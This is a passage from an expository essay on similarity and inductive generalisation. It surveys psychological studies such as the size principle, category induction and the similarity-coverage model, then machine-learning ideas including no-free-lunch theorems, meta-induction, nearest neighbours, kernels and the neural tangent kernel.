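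Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the idea more directly. They found the feature weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings, then checked whether larger features had smaller weights. The average correlation between size and weight was −0.43 over 15 categories of words, such as birds and tools. It was −0.63 over 17 smaller collections, though some of these correlations rested on only two or three features. For photographs, with features taken from an image-recognition network, it was −0.42. Larger features therefore had smaller weights nearly everywhere, as the size principle predicts. But the principle also predicts that weights fall in exact inverse proportion to size, and the rate at which they fell varied widely for no reason that Peterson and Griffiths could find.

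The finding also doesn't show that people assume random sampling. Peterson and Griffiths explain that Daniel Navarro and Amy Perfors derived the same relation in 2010 without assuming any sampling, by supposing that people look for features found only in things that are very alike. Small groups meet that standard more easily.

A better test is whether generalisation narrows as examples accumulate. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, told 22 students, for instance, at which temperatures a bacterium was known to survive, and asked about 24 other temperatures. They then added more examples and asked again. Where the outermost example stayed the same, the judged probabilities beyond it fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points at each step, and by 3.0 in a second experiment with 20 people. The effect is slight, although many of these questions concerned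 values far outside the examples, where probabilities were presumably already low and had little room to fall.

Navarro and colleagues supposed that a learner treats only a proportion θ of the examples as random draws from the set, and the rest as uninformative. (This θ is unrelated to Tversky's.) They give the example of someone learning how strong beer is from four Australian beers of 4.5 or 4.6 per cent, two of them the same brand. If she treated these as independent random draws from all beers, she would be much too surprised by a Belgian beer of 8.5 per cent.

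θ makes a large difference. Under full strong sampling (θ = 1), an example inside a region that covers a quarter of the scale is four times as likely as it would be if the region covered the whole scale. With θ at 0.2, it is 1.6 times as likely. After ten such examples the factors are about a million and 110, so a learner with the lower θ needs more examples to reach the same conclusion. Most participants fell between weak and strong sampling, but they varied widely, and some didn't narrow their generalisations at all.

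The second experiment also varied the story. Some participants read that a local guide had given them good fruit to eat, which implies strong sampling, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. This made no detectable difference to θ. Navarro and colleagues suspect the hint was too subtle, which is possible with groups of eight and twelve. But the result is awkward for the Bayesian account, in which how much people can learn from examples depends on how the examples came about.

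### Does similarity come from generalisation, or the reverse?

Quine held that a creature needs a sense of similarity before it can generalise, and many psychologists likewise treat similarity as more basic. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that a good theory of similarity is more likely to depend on a theory of generalisation than the reverse. Whether a new item has a given property is an objective question, and we can work out how a rational learner should answer it, whereas similarity, as Goodman complained, is slippery. On their view, how similar two things are depends at least partly on how probable it is that what is true of one is true of the other.

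In *Exhuming similarity* (2002), Dedre Gentner, who studies analogy, points out that the Bayesian formula predicts some asymmetries in the wrong direction. Tversky's asymmetry requires the distinctive features of the thing being judged to count for more than those of the thing it is compared with, and the formula reverses these weights. On the simplest reading, someone asked how similar Nepal is to China judges how safely she can generalise from China to Nepal. China has many distinctive features, so the formula predicts a low rating, and a higher one when she is asked how similar China is to Nepal. People's ratings go the other way. Tenenbaum and Griffiths had left open that a judgement of similarity might reflect generalisation in either direction, or some mixture. If it reflects generalisation from Nepal to China, the order comes out right, but then we need another theory to say which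 direction people use.

Gentner also disputed Tenenbaum and Griffiths's treatment of relations. People often care more about a relation among the parts of a thing than about a single part, and they thought this might happen when fewer possible things share the relation than share the part. If patterns are made of three shapes drawn from ten, there are 10 patterns in which all three are the same, 100 with a triangle on top, and 720 in which all three differ. In an informal survey, 9 out of 10 people found a shared "all the same" more striking than a shared triangle on top, but 8 out of 10 found the shared triangle more striking than a shared "all different". Gentner replied by asking whether a blacksmith repairing a horseshoe was more like a blacksmith having lunch or an electrician repairing a heater. Of 19 people, 15 chose the electrician, though repairing is common and blacksmiths are rare.

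We could defend the size principle by saying that the shared feature is "a tradesman repairing something that belongs to his trade", which is much narrower than "repairing". The defence may be correct, but it relies on choosing a different hypothesis after seeing the result, and someone free to do this can explain almost any judgement.

The same difficulty appears in the number game. "Multiples of ten except 20 and 70" fits the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, and because it has eight members instead of ten, its likelihood is about 2.4 times that of "multiples of ten". Yet nobody takes it seriously. Tenenbaum and Griffiths accounted for this by giving it a very low prior probability, and acknowledged that their theory doesn't explain where the priors come from. The hypothesis resembles grue, and excluding it takes the kind of judgement Goodman was asking about. The formula specifies how to combine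 hypotheses, but most of what the learner predicts depends on which hypotheses she started with.

Some of these starting points seem to come from similarity. Researchers can find people's hypotheses about numbers by asking them how alike the digits are and looking for the overlapping groups that best explain the answers. Tversky reports an analysis of this kind by Shepard and Phipps Arabie, in which the most heavily weighted groups were 2, 4 and 8, then 6 to 9, then 3, 6 and 9. Tenenbaum later used groups like these, extended to 100, to model the number game, and the model fit people's answers very well. Tenenbaum and Griffiths suggested that noticing a cluster of similar things may raise a learner's prior that they share some property she hasn't yet met. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum built hypotheses by an automatic method that needs no labelled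 examples, and argued that the resulting model explains human inferences better than similarity does. Gentner thinks that comparing things could supply the hypotheses.

Poth concludes that the Bayesian account complements theories of similarity but can't replace them. It unifies patterns of generalisation that Shepard and Tversky had explained separately, but it does so by leaving open what a concept is and how to measure its size. A learner who prefers "edible mushroom" to "mushroom" because it is the smaller concept can't count every past and future mushroom, so she needs another way to judge size, such as how widely the mushrooms she has seen are spread across a space of colours and shapes.

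In *Some specifics about generalization*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) answered critics who doubted the value of their approach by arguing that a rational statistical analysis adds to models of mental representation and process. It does, because the size principle implies that a fourth example between 52 and 60 should make 70 less likely, which neither a distance between two items nor a count of their shared features implies. The approach is less successful as a theory of where similarity comes from, because Quine's argument applies to it too. A learner needs some weighting of hypotheses to learn anything from her first example, so she can't acquire all her hypotheses from experience, and that initial weighting already makes some things more alike for her than others.

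## When do people set similarity aside?

In the number game, a learner who has seen 60 and prefers 80 to 51 is relying on what she knows about multiples of ten, and very little on closeness on the number line. Psychologists have also looked for cases with ordinary objects and animals where people judge one option more similar but another more likely.

In the best-known case, from 1989, Lance Rips described to people a round object three inches across, which is too big for a quarter (an American coin just under an inch wide) and very small for a pizza. People who judged similarity tended to find the object more like the quarter, while people who judged what it was tended to choose pizza. Mints make quarters all one size, but a cook can make a pizza as small as she likes. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches across with a standard deviation of 4 inches, and quarters have a standard deviation of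 a hundredth of an inch. The object is then 9 inches from the average pizza and about 2 from the average quarter, but those distances are 2.25 standard deviations for pizzas and about 200 for quarters.

Rips's result is evidence against any theory that people classify things by their plain distance from typical members. How often people set similarity aside is less clear. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman reproduced the result in 1994 only when people had to think aloud as they decided, which suggests that applying a rule such as "coins can't be that big" takes some deliberation.

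### Names against looks

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds generalise by category or by appearance. A child saw pictures of a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter said that the fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin comes up for air, and then asked about the shark, calling it "this fish". Across twenty such sets, the children followed the category 68 per cent of the time. Other children, who saw only the shark and heard no facts, answered correctly 53 per cent of the time, so the first group was not simply reporting what it already knew. When the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin", children chose the fact that matched both name and appearance 88 per cent of the time. Appearance therefore still influenced them, as it did the undergraduates, who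 followed the category in 86 per cent of similar problems.

Gelman and Markman tested whether the children were only matching words. When the labels were synonyms, so that one rabbit was a "rabbit" and the other a "bunny", children chose by category 63 per cent of the time. When children instead had to decide which colour of dot to put on the third picture, where the category is irrelevant, the figure was 57 per cent, which was not reliably above chance. With sixteen children in each group, a six-point gap is only weak evidence that the children were reasoning rather than matching words.

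The third study used facts that depend more on an animal's size and build than on its kind, such as its weight or whether its legs get cold at night. Category choices dropped to 49 per cent. Of the twenty children, four consistently chose by looks, four consistently chose by category, and the other twelve were inconsistent. So some four-year-olds already treat breathing and weight as different sorts of property, while others rely on category for both.

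*When Looks Are Everything* (2007) casts doubt on how far this extends beyond familiar words. Children of four and five learned to sort invented animal-like creatures into categories that cut across appearance. They used the categories correctly when sorting, but ignored them when predicting a creature's other properties. A child who hears "fish" may draw on what she has already heard about fish, but she has no such knowledge of an invented category. The variety within a category may matter too. A neural-network model by Loose and Mareschal predicts that children will rely on names over looks only when the members of a category look very different from one another. The three studies in *Inductive Reasoning Revisited* tested this and found that children's reliance on names did vary with the conditions. If variety does matter, the children resemble Rips's adults, who took into account that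 pizzas vary.

### The property chooses the comparison

The weight questions suggest that the best source for an inference depends on what is being inferred. Heit and Rubinstein (1994) tested this with adults in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*. In two of their three experiments, people read that one kind of animal had some property and judged how likely another kind was to have it. Inferences to hawks were stronger from another bird than from tigers when the property was anatomical, but stronger from tigers, which also hunt, when it was behavioural.

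A single figure for how alike hawks and tigers are cannot produce both results, but separate figures for anatomy and behaviour can. Suppose a sparrow's similarity to a hawk is 0.9 in anatomy and 0.3 in behaviour, and a tiger's is 0.2 and 0.8. If anatomy gets a weight of 0.8 and behaviour 0.2, the sparrow scores 0.78 and the tiger 0.32. With the weights swapped, the sparrow scores 0.42 and the tiger 0.68. Medin and colleagues argued that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, and here the property being inferred determines which respects matter most. Heit's *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction* takes a similar approach, applying Tversky's contrast model to such effects.

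### Similarity plus coverage

The most influential formal theory of these judgements uses only one measure of similarity. Daniel Osherson and four colleagues published the *similarity-coverage model* in 1990. It deals with arguments such as "seals and squirrels have enzyme X132, so all mammals do", where the property is *blank*, meaning that people recognise it as biological and know little else about it. The strength of an argument is

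α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ between people. Similarity here means how close the conclusion animal is to the nearest premise animal. To find coverage, we take the smallest ordinary category that includes the premises and the conclusion, find how similar each member is to its nearest premise animal, and average the results. When the conclusion is about the whole category, the two parts are the same number and α drops out.

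Suppose the only mammals are horses, rhinos, seals, dolphins, squirrels and mice. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other member of its pair (horses and rhinos, seals and dolphins, squirrels and mice), and 0.2 to the rest. The table shows the calculation for two arguments that conclude that all mammals have the enzyme.

| Mammal | Nearest premise, from horses and rhinos | Nearest premise, from seals and squirrels |
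|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Rhino | 1 | 0.2 |
| Seal | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Squirrel | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mouse | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.67 |

People also find the second argument stronger. Keynes would have agreed, since seals and squirrels share fewer of the properties that might be the real explanation. The model predicts the same preference without considering rival explanations, which matters when diverse premises share a conspicuous feature. Heit and Feeney, in *Relations between premise similarity and inductive strength*, report considerable evidence that people prefer diverse premises, but also discuss this exception. Camels and desert rats, for instance, are very different mammals, but someone told that both have a property may suspect that it has to do with living in deserts, and hesitate to extend it to seals. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003) predicted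 exceptions of this kind from the idea that people look for whatever would make the premises relevant to each other.

### Where coverage goes wrong

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, found a cleaner failure of similarity, because it involves no special knowledge of mechanisms. They told twenty people that native American artefacts lie under many large American cities, some kinds under many and others under only a few. The participants ranked arguments about nine cities, such as "Seattle and Boston have artefacts of type X, so Minneapolis does", then drew a map of the cities. Distances on these maps served as the measure of similarity.

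For conclusions about all the cities, the similarity-coverage model's predictions correlated with people's rankings at only 0.41. The model rates Denver, Durham and Seattle as better evidence than Boston, Orlando and San Francisco, because cities nearer the middle are close to more of the others. The same problem arises with seven towns in a row, a mile apart. If similarity falls in a straight line from 1 at no distance to 0 at six miles, finding an artefact in the second and sixth towns gives a coverage of 0.86, while finding it in the first and seventh gives 0.79. But if artefacts of one type lie in an unbroken stretch, as Shepard assumed of consequential regions, finds in the first and seventh towns imply that every town between them has the artefact too.

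Kemp and Tenenbaum got a correlation of 0.86 when they fed the same similarities into their own Bayesian calculation, so the similarities were not the problem. On arguments about animals and blank properties, the older model did about as well as anything Kemp and Tenenbaum proposed. Given people's own ratings of similarity, its predictions correlated with their judgements at between 0.88 and 0.95 across five sets of arguments.

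### Trees, thresholds and food webs

Like Tenenbaum and Griffiths, they start from hypotheses about exactly which things have the property, but they also explain where the prior probabilities come from. A *structure* records how the things are related, and a *process* specifies how a property tends to be distributed over that structure.

For a blank biological property, the structure is a family tree, and the process makes neighbours on the tree likely to match while allowing exceptions. Suppose we are considering cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys, and we learn that cheetahs have the property and monkeys don't. That leaves four hypotheses about which animals have it. In Kemp and Tenenbaum's illustration, their priors were 0.08 for "cheetahs and lions", 0.05 for "cheetahs alone", 0.05 for "cheetahs, lions and gorillas", and 0.01 for "cheetahs and gorillas". Two of the four include lions,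 so the probability that lions have the property is 0.13/0.19, or 0.68. If we replace the tree with a line and keep the same process, generalisation falls off approximately exponentially with distance, much as in Shepard's law. For the cities, the structure is a map.

Inferences about disease depend on which species eats which rather than on similarity, because disease travels from prey to predator. Kemp and Tenenbaum assume that each species catches a disease from outside the food web with probability 0.1, and that an infected prey species passes it to its predator with probability 0.6. In a web of only gazelles and lions, the probability that lions have the disease is 0.64 if gazelles have it. The probability that gazelles have it is only 0.42 if lions do, since the lions may have caught it elsewhere.

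They tested this on data from experiments by Patrick Shafto and colleagues, who taught people two food webs, one set on an island and one among mammals, and then asked about a new disease and a new gene. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings.

| Model | Disease, island | Disease, mammals | Gene, island | Gene, mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food web, passing upwards from prey | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
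| Family tree, neighbours match | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Food web, neighbours match | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.37 | −0.10 |

In the last row, species count as similar if they are close together in the food web, regardless of who eats whom. This measure is enough to recover most, but not all, of the pattern for diseases.

The third kind of structure is a line with a threshold. People know roughly how tough various animals' skins are, and "has skin that is more resistant to penetration than most synthetic fibres" holds of every animal above some point on that scale. Finding that squirrels have such skin is better evidence that elephants do than finding that rhinos have it, because the threshold must be low if squirrels are above it.

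### Theories, or the right respects?

One interpretation of these findings is that people set similarity aside when they have a theory or know a causal mechanism, and fall back on it when they don't. Another is that they always rely on similarity, but the kind they use depends on the property they are generalising.

The second reading easily explains the hawks and tigers, and the difference between genes and diseases, at least until direction matters. It can even explain the pizza case if we measure distance relative to how much each category varies, although that is not the similarity people report when asked. But it can explain almost anything if we choose the respects after seeing the answers, so a fair test has to fix them first.

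People come close to setting similarity aside in the threshold cases. Rhinos are more like elephants than squirrels are, both in general and in the toughness of their skin, which is the one respect the question concerns. So measuring similarity only in that respect doesn't explain these cases. Kemp and Tenenbaum compared a similarity model with a threshold model on four sets of judgements, two about animals and two about how much the graduates of various colleges earn. They placed each item on a single scale according to how likely people had thought it was, beforehand, to have the property. The similarity model, in which neighbours on that scale tend to match, correlated with people's judgements at between 0.09 and 0.57. The threshold model used the same scale, and its correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96. Both models had the advantage of a scale based on people's own expectations about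 the property.

The direction of inference provides a second test. The distance between gazelles and lions is the same both ways, however its dimensions are weighted. Tversky's model allows asymmetry, but its weights would have to favour the inference from prey to predator for diseases and neither direction for genes. Only somebody who already knew how diseases spread would set them that way, so knowledge of causes explains the pattern, and calling the result similarity adds nothing.

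In other cases the two readings differ less than they seem to. "Neighbours on the family tree tend to match" is itself a small theory about how biological properties are distributed. Evolution gives a good reason for it, and it implies that going by similarity is right. This also fits the more recent evidence on blank properties, from the students who mapped twenty mammals and from Marjieh and colleagues' enzyme question. Neither study gave people a mechanism to reason about, so neither could have shown them setting similarity aside.

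It is harder to explain how people decide which structure a question calls for, and Kemp and Tenenbaum leave most of that problem open. They chose the tree, the map, the web and the threshold themselves, knowing what each property was. They have shown that a program can choose a structure when it has plenty of data. Given many features of animals, it selects a tree, and given the votes of Supreme Court judges, it selects a line from liberal to conservative. But someone who reads a single sentence about an enzyme or a parasite doesn't have that data, and has to choose a structure based on the wording.

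Hurrying people is one way to see how they reason by default. In 2007, Shafto, John Coley and Dylan Baldwin found that time pressure weakened people's use of ecological relations but left inferences along taxonomic lines largely intact. Smith and Sloman's finding about thinking aloud supports the same conclusion. Overall similarity between kinds seems to come to mind quickly and with little effort, while knowledge of what eats what, or of how big a coin can be, has to be retrieved deliberately.

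## How is similarity built into learning algorithms?

Kemp and Tenenbaum chose the tree, the map and the food web before their program saw any data. Anyone who designs a learning algorithm makes a choice of this kind, knowingly or not. In machine learning, a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Without such a bias, it couldn't generalise at all. The most common bias is to treat similar inputs alike.

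### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning requires bias, and a small example shows why. Suppose berries are red or green, round or long, and soft or hard. That makes eight kinds, and if each kind is either sweet or sour, there are 2^8, or 256, ways to label them. Someone tastes five kinds and finds that the three red ones are sweet and the two green ones, both long, are sour. Her tastings rule out 248 labellings and leave eight. She hasn't tried the hard, long red kind or the two round green kinds, and each of these is sweet in four of the remaining labellings and sour in the other four. If she treats those eight labellings alike, she has no reason to predict sweet over sour for any kind she hasn't tasted.

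To predict anything, she has to favour some labellings over others. In 1996 the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert showed that no way of doing this is better than any other if we average over all the labellings. Such results are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. The table shows how many of the three untasted kinds each of three rules gets right under each of the eight remaining possibilities.

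| Taste of the red, hard green and soft green kinds | "Sweet if red" | The opposite rule | "Always sweet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sweet, sweet, sweet | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| sweet, sweet, sour | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| sweet, sour, sweet | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| sweet, sour, sour | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| sour, sweet, sweet | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| sour, sweet, sour | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| sour, sour, sweet | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| sour, sour, sour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
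| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5 correct predictions out of 3. Whatever it predicts for the three kinds, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. Wolpert's theorem extends this result to any finite number of inputs and labels, and to noisy data.

The theorem depends on how we measure error. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, points out that Wolpert's strong version applies only to measures that count every wrong prediction as equally bad. Suppose each berry is either sour (0) or sweet (1), and a learner may predict any number from 0 to 1 and is scored by the square of the error. Predicting 1 gives a squared error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 over all labellings, while predicting 0.5 always gives 0.25. A learner who always predicts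 0.5 therefore does better on average, without learning anything from the berries.

### What does the theorem show?

Giving the eight labellings equal weight is the same as giving every arrangement of Carnap's beads the same probability. Under that assumption, the chance of another scarlet bead stayed at one half however many had turned up. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) therefore object, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, that the average describes a world in which learning is impossible. All learners can be expected to do equally badly in such a world.

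Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the equal-weight average over labellings as a tool for comparing algorithms, and doesn't claim that all labellings are equally probable in the world. Anyone who thinks some labellings are more probable still has to say which ones, because for every set of probabilities that favours one algorithm over a second, there is another that favours the second.

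Wolpert's favourite example concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between algorithms. A scientist sets aside part of her data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the part she set aside. Her rival uses anti-cross-validation and picks the one that predicts it worst. By the theorem, the two methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct problems on which the rival wins, and that no scientist would use the rival's method. But he says the assumption about the world that would justify this preference has "never been formalized".

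Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert should have to justify his equal weights before anyone has to justify departing from them. They accept a weaker result that needs no weights, which is that any rule whose only input is data will fail on some problem that another such rule solves. But they argue that many standard algorithms are not rules of this kind, because they also take a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. Cross-validation, for example, takes a list of candidates. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, we can prove that it tends to choose a candidate that is nearly the best on the list, but anti-cross-validation has no such guarantee.

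This seems to describe good practice correctly. A fruit grower who uses "sweet if red" relies on what she knows about ripening, and doesn't need a principle about the whole universe. But that knowledge came from earlier inductions, which relied on other assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this replaces Hume's circle with a regress.

The theorem covers only part of Hume's argument in any case. It shows that nobody can prove by mathematics alone that a learning rule will succeed, much as Hume said that nobody can demonstrate that the course of nature won't change. It doesn't address whether experience could justify the rule. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it formalises Goodman's riddle instead. The berry table supports him, since "sweet if red" and its rivals agree on all five tastings and differ only on what nobody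 has tried, like "green" and "grue". (Sterkenburg and Grünwald also count Watanabe's theorem of the ugly duckling as a precursor.)

A further reply, made in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), is that real problems share a great deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. Preferring labellings that a short computer program can produce is enough to learn whenever the true labelling is one of these. This explains how one algorithm can succeed at many tasks. It does not answer Hume, because we know from experience that problems so far have had this structure, and expecting the same of future ones is itself induction.

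### Choosing among methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks we can justify induction without assuming anything about the world. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he calls Wolpert's result "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" and responds with a method for choosing among methods.

Imagine several forecasters who predict the next event in a long series, and someone who keeps their scores. *Meta-induction* bases her own prediction on theirs, according to their past success. She can't safely just copy whoever is leading, because a malicious forecaster could start failing as soon as she copied him. It is safer to average all the predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with each forecaster's past success. If there are m forecasters and n rounds, and errors range from 0 to 1 on a suitable scale, her success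 rate can't fall short of the best forecaster's by more than

1.77 √(ln m / n).

With ten forecasters, the most she can lose is 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. This holds for every possible series of events, including one designed to mislead her. Schurz adds that ordinary scientific induction has had a better record so far than clairvoyance or guesswork, so by meta-induction we should follow it.

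The guarantee doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because meta-induction may do slightly worse than a rival in many worlds and far better in a few, and the average doesn't show this. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the guarantee but says that under standard decision theory it gives no reason to prefer the method. Schurz replies that weighting all infinite series equally gives probability zero to those in which meta-induction outdoes inferior methods, and that we shouldn't rule those series out in advance.

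Wolpert also offers a version of the theorem that averages over all possible sets of probabilities, so that he doesn't have to choose one. Schurz is right that this brings back the equal weights, because averaging over every way of distributing probability among the eight labellings of the berries gives each labelling 1/8.

Schurz's second step is weaker than his first. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, imagines a forecaster who has always agreed with scientific induction but will disagree from the next round on. The two have identical records, so meta-induction gives them identical weights. Someone who predicts that emeralds will be grue is such a forecaster until 2050. Schurz would exclude these forecasters because their rules are more complex, but Bakshi answers that a preference for simple rules is already an assumption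 about the world. This objection seems correct. After 2050 the scorekeeper would soon learn whom to trust, but her guarantee doesn't help her predict the colour of the first emerald.

### Neighbours

The plainest way to build similarity into an algorithm is to give a new item the label of the most similar stored example, which is called the *nearest neighbour* rule. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, worked out how well it does with an unlimited supply of examples. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. With two categories, the nearest neighbour rule's error rate is at least R* and at most

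2R*(1 − R*).

Suppose that 90 per cent of berries with a certain appearance are sweet. The best rule calls them all sweet and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule instead predicts that a new berry will taste like the most similar berry among the examples. With enough examples, that neighbour looks almost exactly like the new berry, so it too has a 90 per cent chance of being sweet. The prediction is wrong when the two berries differ, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. With enough examples, the rule's error rate is never more than twice the lowest possible. If we take a vote among many neighbours, and increase their number more slowly than the number of examples, the error rate approaches the lowest possible.

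Cover and Hart's result assumes that the chance of sweetness changes gradually with appearance almost everywhere, and it describes what happens with unlimited data. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, for a finite sample every classifier still has the same average error over all possible distributions.

The rule also needs a measure of distance, and the choice of units can change which stored example is nearest. Suppose a new berry is 12 millimetres wide and weighs 3 grams. One stored berry has the same width but weighs 5 grams, and another has the same weight but is 15 millimetres wide. The first is nearer, at a distance of 2 rather than 3. If we measure width in centimetres, the distances are 2 and 0.3, so the second is nearer. Goodman's question about who chooses the respects and their weights therefore applies to this algorithm too, and here the programmer chooses them.

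### Kernels and exemplars

A *kernel* is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. As *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, a *kernel machine* compares a new input x with each training example x_i and combines the results:

f(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b.

The a_i are weights that the algorithm learns, and b is a constant. In most applications someone chooses K beforehand. One common choice is the *Gaussian kernel*, which falls off with the square of the distance. Another is the *Laplace kernel*,

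K(x, x_i) = e^(−kd),

where d is the distance between the two inputs. This is the same formula as Shepard's law. Kernels in the standard theory are symmetrical, so they can't by themselves reproduce Tversky's finding that people think North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea.

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's exemplar model of 1986 applies a similar idea to how people categorise things. The probability that people place a new item in a category is its summed similarity to that category's stored examples, divided by its summed similarity to the stored examples of all the categories. In most versions, similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Attention can stretch the dimensions that matter, so that differences along them reduce similarity more.

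*Generalization and similarity in exemplar models of categorization* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) shows that Nosofsky's model is closely related to *kernel logistic regression*, a statistical method that uses a kernel machine to estimate the probability of a category. The same is true of ALCOVE, a 1992 network model based on Nosofsky's.

The exemplar model and the kernel machine differ mainly in their weights. Suppose someone has tasted two sweet berries, at positions 0 and 0.1 on a line, and a sour one at 2, and now finds a berry at 1. With k equal to 1, the new berry's summed similarity is 0.77 to the sweet berries and 0.37 to the sour one, so the exemplar model gives a 68 per cent chance that it is sweet. A kernel machine with b at zero, fitted to give exactly 1 for the sweet berries and −1 for the sour one, learns weights of 0.52, 0.70 and −1.18. At position 1 it gives 0.05,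 which is almost neutral, because the two sweet berries are near duplicates and share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone.

Jäkel and colleagues compare exemplar models with kernel methods to answer the complaint that exemplar models only memorise and so can't generalise well. Kernel methods also store examples, and they are very successful. But they usually add *regularisation*, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps them from fitting every accident in the data. Exemplar models could easily include such a penalty, so similarity needn't be the only thing that controls generalisation in people either.

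### Similarity from overlapping units

A network can have a kernel without storing any examples. In Shepard and Kannappan's small network, a response spread from one stimulus to another through the units the two stimuli shared, so the number of shared units acted as a kernel.

If every unit covers 4 steps of the scale, two stimuli one step apart share three units, and the gradient is a straight line that reaches zero at four steps. If there are also units covering 12 steps, a third as common as the narrow ones, the overlap at distances of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12 steps is 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, as a proportion of the maximum. The curve is steep while the narrow units overlap and flatter once only the wide ones do. If there are units of every width, and the total strength of the units of each width falls by the same fraction with each extra step, the gradient is exactly exponential. This is the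 same calculation as Shepard's average over consequential regions, with units in place of hypotheses.

*Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* gets an approximately exponential gradient from a different design, a network with a unit for each feature of a pattern and another for each pair of features. With three features, two patterns share six units if they match in all three, three units if they match in two, one if they match in one, and none if they match in none. The overlap falls by half with the first mismatch and by two thirds with the second. Adding a unit for the triple and one that is always on would make the overlaps 8, 4, 2 and 1, an exact exponential. Watanabe found that all things are equally similar if we count every predicate, including those formed with "or" and "not". Counting only features and their combinations with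 "and" gives a gradient like Shepard's.

### Learning the space

In all these methods, the designer decides how to measure similarity before training begins. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, mostly leaves this to training. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. *Gradient descent* trains the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. The last layer usually just computes weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before it, so if we treat those outputs as coordinates, the network has learned a space in which a simple rule separates the categories.

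Earlier we called birds "even" if they are both white and large, or neither. Suppose that even birds migrate and the rest don't. If we describe birds by colour and size, a large white bird's nearest neighbours are the small white one and the large grey one, and neither migrates. The nearest neighbour rule is therefore wrong about every kind of bird. But a network can develop a hidden unit that responds only to even birds, so that it represents the large white bird and the small grey one as similar. A network can thus learn from data respects of similarity that its designer never thought of.

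The network still needs an inductive bias to find a good space, and this bias is harder to identify. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the photographs in a standard collection random labels. Networks that classify new photographs well when trained on the true labels could also fit the random labels almost perfectly. So the networks can represent almost any labelling, and the bias must lie in which of the many perfect fits the training finds.

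For simple linear models, we know which solution training finds. Suppose f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only example is the input (1, 1) with the value 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. If training starts from zero, each step adds a multiple of the input (1, 1) to the weights, so they stay equal and end at (1, 1). This is the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

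The mathematician and computer scientist Mikhail Belkin has proposed a more general principle, that successful methods choose the smoothest function that fits the data. A smooth function gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so this is again a bias towards similarity. Belkin's wording allows for different notions of smoothness. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the smoothness or simplicity of a single fitted function with good predictions. In their view, calling the bias "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like ordinary scientific caution. Their criticism seems fair, because a function that is smooth in one space may be very jagged in another, as the migrating birds show. The value of the principle therefore depends on the notion of similarity behind it.

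### Is a trained network a kernel machine?

Gradient descent itself gives a network a kernel. When we train on an example x_i, each weight changes in proportion to its effect on the output for x_i. The output for some other input x then changes in proportion to

K(x, x_i) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x_i)/∂w),

where the sum runs over all the weights w. This is the *neural tangent kernel*. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, so it measures how far learning about x_i carries over to x. For a linear model it is just x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ and so on, and it stays the same throughout training.

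In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that the kernel of a neural network with infinitely wide layers stays the same during training if the weights start at suitable random values. Training such a network to minimise squared error is equivalent to using a kernel machine whose kernel depends only on the network's design.

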